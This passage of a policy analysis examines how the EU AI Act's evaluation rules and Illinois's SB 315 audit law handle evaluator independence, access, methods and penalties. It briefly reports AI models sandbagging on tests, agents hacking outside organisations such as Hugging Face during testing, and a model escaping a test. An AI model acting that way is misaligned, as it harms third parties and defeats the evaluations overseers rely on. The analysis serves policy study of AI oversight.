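The Commission can find experts by publishing an open call, choosing from a standing list it drew up after such a call, appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or using the EU's public procurement procedures. The provider doesn't choose the evaluator in any of these cases, which deals with the problem of lenient inspectors that Raji and colleagues described.

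Experts must be independent of any AI provider. In judging whether they are, the Commission has to take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. METR, for example, had an agreement with OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and used free credits for OpenAI's models. If the Commission wanted METR to evaluate an OpenAI model in early 2027, it would have to consider both facts, but it could still decide that METR was independent enough. This flexibility is useful while there are few evaluators, but it also means that nobody can be sure in advance who will qualify. A company that disliked the result could argue in court that the Commission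 had weighed the ties wrongly.

Providers may object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations", but they have no veto. The Commission may end an appointment in response only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria. This high bar makes sense because a company could otherwise delay an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another. The Commission may also end an appointment if new circumstances cast serious doubt on an expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

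### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and invited comments, as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports. One of the more detailed responses, Uuk's (2026) *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* for the Future of Life Institute, supported the broad access powers. It cited METR's April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 as an example of why they were needed. METR reported at the time that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model.

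Uuk thought the rules on independence were weaker than those of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare their interests from the previous five years. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations.

| What Uuk recommended | What the final regulation has |
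|---|---|
| Public declarations of interests over the past three years | Experts must make a declaration, which the draft did not require; no duty to publish it in the regulation |
| A duty to end an appointment if an expert is no longer independent | A power to do so, but no duty |
| A 12-month ban on joining a provider after an evaluation | None |
| Emergency measures available throughout a case | Available only before formal proceedings open |
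| Confidentiality for businesses that complain about a provider | No explicit protection of their identity |
| Clear rules on repeated fines for continuing breaches | Mentions such fines but gives no grounds or amounts |
| Published summaries of findings, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | None |
| Evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk | No rule on duration |
| Access to versions both with and without safeguards | Not explicit, though access can match that of employees |

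Uuk proposed delaying the strict rules until August 2028. Before then, people could have come straight from an AI company to work as evaluators, provided they had no current ties to any provider. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would have excluded them. This seems a better answer to the shortage than the final text, because it would have let in people who know from recent experience how companies train and test their models, and everyone would have known when the rules would tighten.

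The lack of any restriction on evaluators' later employment is a more serious gap, because an expert who hopes to work for a provider has a reason to be lenient with it. The regulation requires outside lawyers and technical experts who have seen the Commission's confidential file on a provider's behalf to inform the Commission if they take a job with that provider or a competitor within three years. It contains no such rule for the Commission's own evaluators, who may have had access to the model's weights.

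### The first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million.

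The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office is therefore asking about external evaluation, even though Article 55 doesn't mention it.

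Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating two of the companies that received requests, OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient. Each company has since answered two formal requests, 黃 (2026) reports in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*. The second request covered how many such incidents had happened, how many had affected the EU, and how the company had changed its risk assessments.

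Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92 and had fined neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. An insufficient reply is one of the two grounds for an evaluation, so these cases could lead to the first one.

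They may also show how early in a model's life the Commission can act. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly doesn't apply to such activities. An unnamed Commission official replied that the rules can apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents broke into, has customers in the EU. Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better for the tests themselves. But both companies also sell models in the EU and have to assess those models' risks, and an escape during testing may be evidence that they did so badly. If Scannell is right, the Commission may have no power to examine a model that a company uses only internally, however dangerous it is.

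### Can the AI Office do the work?

The EU gave the AI Office a 38-person enforcement team on 31 July, according to 黃. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Not all 38 will be able to run an evaluation, since enforcement also needs lawyers and investigators. Even METR's narrow investigation of one incident at OpenAI took three people days of work.

The Office will therefore depend partly on contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about nine million euros in total, mostly for help with particular risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors give the Office skills it lacks, but they come from the same small group of organisations that providers hire. As the Code leads to more evaluations, more of these organisations will have had a contract with a provider in the previous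 12 months, and the Commission will find it harder to recruit experts without such ties.

### No set method and no pass mark

Neither the Code nor the regulation prescribes a specific test for models. The Code sets standards for a good evaluation and lists risks to cover, but the provider and its evaluators choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the grading method. The regulation also doesn't specify the method for the Commission's own evaluations.

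Under the Code, each provider writes its own "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so there is no common pass mark. Suppose outside evaluators find that beginners complete 30 per cent of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help, and 20 per cent with an ordinary search engine. One signatory could delay release because of this result and another could judge the risk tolerable, and both could be following the Code. If the Commission disagreed with the second signatory, it would have to show that the result raised a "serious and substantiated concern", a phrase that no court has yet applied to an AI model.

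Leaving out a fixed score was sensible in 2025, given the weaknesses of benchmarks, but the lack of a common method is harder to justify. The AI Office could publish minimum conditions for each of the four risks, such as which version of the model to test, how many attempts to allow and what to report, and revise them every year. Without them, two evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model, and a provider facing a fine could challenge the Commission's choice of test as well as the result.

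The Office plans to discuss some of the other gaps at an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, which places outside evaluators inside the companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about how long evaluators should stay, on what grounds a provider may redact or delay their findings, and who could grade the evaluators, but not about what result would be good enough.

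## The Illinois audit law of 2026

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with part of the law and with its own published safety rules, but the law does not require the auditor or any other outsider to test a model.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315 after its bill number, on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported the signing that day in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Law firms disagree about the date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also gives 6 July, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. The bill had passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and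 the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

### Which developers and which risks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later training counts towards the total. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to refine it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the law would apply.

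A frontier model developer needs an audit only if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so xAI would have to count SpaceX's revenue. But a start-up that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing could train an equally powerful model without an audit.

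The safety rules cover only "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The audit therefore does not cover bias, or bad medical advice that harms thousands of people one at a time.

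The duties start in stages:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Annual disclosure statements to the state, public reports on new models, and reports of serious incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| 1 January 2028 | The developer's published safety framework and the annual audit |
| 1 January 2029 | The state's own yearly report, which may recommend changes to the law |

A company that first qualifies as a large developer after the audits begin gets 90 days before it must hire an auditor.

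### What the auditor checks

A developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it uses third parties to assess risk.

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the law, which sets rules for the framework and the public reports on new models, and bans misleading statements about risk. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the rules on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, because those are in other sections.

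Section 10 does not require the auditor to test a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as requiring "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models", which is misleading because the law requires audits of developers.

The law is less clear about whether a developer has to test its own models. For each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, along with the results. That summary would be hard to make convincing without any testing. But the law doesn't specify any test, and a developer could write a framework that lets it argue that a new model is much like an older one without testing it.

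The developer must also state how far third-party evaluators were involved. It could report no involvement if that were true and consistent with the framework.

### How a weak framework could pass

Suppose two companies each release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in the framework | Ask the model 50 multiple-choice questions, and delay release only if it gets more than 90% right | Have three outside laboratories test the model for 20 days each |
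| What the company did | Asked the questions; the model got 84%, so the company released it | Released the model after two laboratories had finished |
| Likely audit finding | Complied | Departed from the framework |
| Possible penalty for breaking its own framework | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

Company B knows far more about its model, but Company A has the better audit. The auditor can confirm that Company A asked all 50 questions, recorded the answers and applied its rule. Section 10 doesn't ask whether 50 questions were enough, or why the limit was 90 per cent. (The auditor might find that Company B had "substantially complied", which is all the law asks the report to address, but would still have to describe any material departure.)

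The law could therefore encourage companies to promise less. Company B's lawyer would probably suggest replacing "three outside laboratories" with "outside experts where appropriate", which would make the next audit easier.

Some provisions discourage this. Anyone can read the framework, so researchers and journalists can criticise a weak one. The developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so Company B would have to defend its weaker wording in public. The ban on misleading statements would also make it risky for Company A to claim that its quiz showed the model was safe.

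Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to outside testing, with exceptions. If they make the same commitment in their Illinois frameworks, an auditor will have to check whether they kept it.

Scott Wisor, the policy director of Secure AI, helped to shape the bill. He acknowledged its main limit to Dougherty, saying that a company could do everything in its framework, have the evaluator confirm it, and still have "a risky thing to have out in the world". He called the law "a huge step forward" and wanted outsiders to evaluate the risks of the models themselves next.

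His argument for starting with promises is reasonable. An auditor with access to internal records can tell a broken promise from one that a company kept privately, which the researchers who scored the White House commitments from public documents could not do. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move "from transparency to verification". The audit will be most useful where companies have made specific promises, for example about who can copy a model's weights.

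### Access, publication and penalties

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor could ask for test records to check whether a test took place, but would have more trouble justifying access to the model, which is usually not needed to check compliance.

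The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material departures, the reasons for them, and recommendations on compliance where appropriate;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest they had;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses the redactions, but they must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information. It must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

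The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request the report, but the developer may make the permitted redactions in their copy too. This is a weakness, because the officials who enforce the law may not see the passages they most need. Illinois could have required developers to give the state the full report in confidence, especially since the law already exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests.

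A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about risk can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue over these violations. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is about 80 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. The law does not let Illinois withdraw a model because of a bad audit. The published report may matter more than the fine, since customers, insurers and people suing the company over something else could read it.

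The audits may also lag behind the models. They are annual and don't have to come before a release, and the law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. OpenAI's models went from GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an auditor could easily be reviewing decisions about a model that customers no longer use. Krywko similarly notes that assessment methods are developing more slowly than the systems they are supposed to assess.

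### California and New York

SB 315 builds on two laws from late 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

In California and New York, large developers also have to publish a safety framework and report on new models. They must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each model. A developer can meet these disclosure requirements without hiring an outside evaluator. Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois audit as having "no analog in California or New York law". An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

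Similar laws in three states make compliance cheaper, because a company can write one framework for all of them. The Illinois audit could also have effects outside Illinois. If an auditor finds that a developer ignored a framework it also uses in California, officials there can read the published report and start their own inquiry.

### Who would do the audits

The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting or cybersecurity firm could therefore qualify by having used such specialists. That should help with the shortage of evaluators, and a compliance audit also needs fewer people who can design tests than a model evaluation does. But the law doesn't assign a public body to decide who is competent, so the developer makes the first judgement.

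TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to this part of the bill. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. SB 315 directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no generally accepted standard exists for auditing an AI developer's safety framework.

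The objection is weaker than it would be for a law that required auditors to decide whether a model was safe. An auditor needs little subjective judgement to find out whether three laboratories tested a model. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to audit, and much of the subjectivity there comes from the developer's wording.

Other proposals would deal with the auditors themselves. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed standards for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify AI. Its first version also offered developers of certified AI some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. Virginia's HB 797 proposed a study of licensing. The final form of each may differ from the proposal.

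A register would be the easiest of these to set up and would show Illinois developers which auditors were available, but it wouldn't prove that any of them were competent. A licence could, if the state knew what to test applicants on, so a study is a sensible start. Legal protection for certified developers needs more caution, because it would give companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

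The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". But it also argues, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise than a purely internal review. SB 315 mostly avoids the difficulty of measuring models by having auditors check compliance, so its audits will produce little new evidence about the models.

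### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under SB 315's two independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again the following year.

Listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, and the arrangement has failed badly before. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen could have lost both fees if it had given an unfavourable audit. It approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

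In 2002 Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The rules for listed companies are now much stricter than those in SB 315:

| | Financial audits of US listed companies | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor? | A committee of independent directors | The developer, with no rule on who decides |
| May the auditor sell the client other services? | Many kinds are banned | No explicit rule |
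| Must the auditor rotate? | The lead partner must, after five years | No |
| May the auditor's staff join the client? | Only after a one-year gap, for certain senior posts | No rule |
| May the fee depend on the result? | No | No |
| Who inspects the auditors? | A public oversight board | No one |

The second row is uncertain because SB 315 doesn't define "financial interest". The phrase more naturally refers to owning shares or lending money, but a court might decide that a large consulting contract also counts.

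Even detailed rules can miss important ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators, calls its conditions for independence AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these conditions miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The conditions also allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access.

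He illustrates this with a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. His organisation might well pass SB 315's financial-interest test, since neither it nor the company owns any part of the other. The audit report would have to disclose his conflict of interest, but the law wouldn't clearly disqualify him.

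Bak-Coleman concludes that evaluations under AEF-1 are "clearly captured", but the loopholes alone are not enough to support that conclusion. A conflict of interest gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient but doesn't prove that they were. Still, evidence from other industries suggests that such ties affect results often enough to justify stricter rules.

Several people have called for an outside body to oversee or fund the auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund assessors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, criticises the companies' autumn deal with the White House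 and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from an accreditation rule, but her question applies equally to the Illinois law.

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. SB 315 would be better if it let the state assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fee on developers. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the law, so it wouldn't need a new way to collect the money.

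These problems do not make an imperfect audit worse than no audit. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, found that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones but unlikely to be sufficient alone. SB 315 requires the lead auditor to certify the results by signature, and a paid auditor who signs a public report risks their reputation.

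### Federal law and the states

Congress could preempt SB 315, since valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Its members have disagreed about preempting state AI laws since at least July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a national law that would preempt many of them. A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so opponents of SB 315 would need an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

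Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that members of Congress were still introducing and considering AI bills in August. The Center for Democracy and Technology's September survey lists federal bills among proposals for outside assessment. The audits that six companies have promised the White House remain voluntary. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, the Illinois law will take effect on 1 January 2027 and audits will become compulsory a year later.

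OpenAI wants federal rules but has supported "reverse federalism", its term for matching state laws becoming a national standard in practice, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois legislators estimated that their state, California and New York account for roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market, so a company is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for the rest of the country.

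SB 315 also lets Illinois designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent. A developer then counts as complying with the state law to the extent that it follows the federal document. The document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and those audits must cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its reporting of serious incidents. Illinois's own auditors don't have to check incident reporting under Section 15, so the federal audits would have to be broader on this point.
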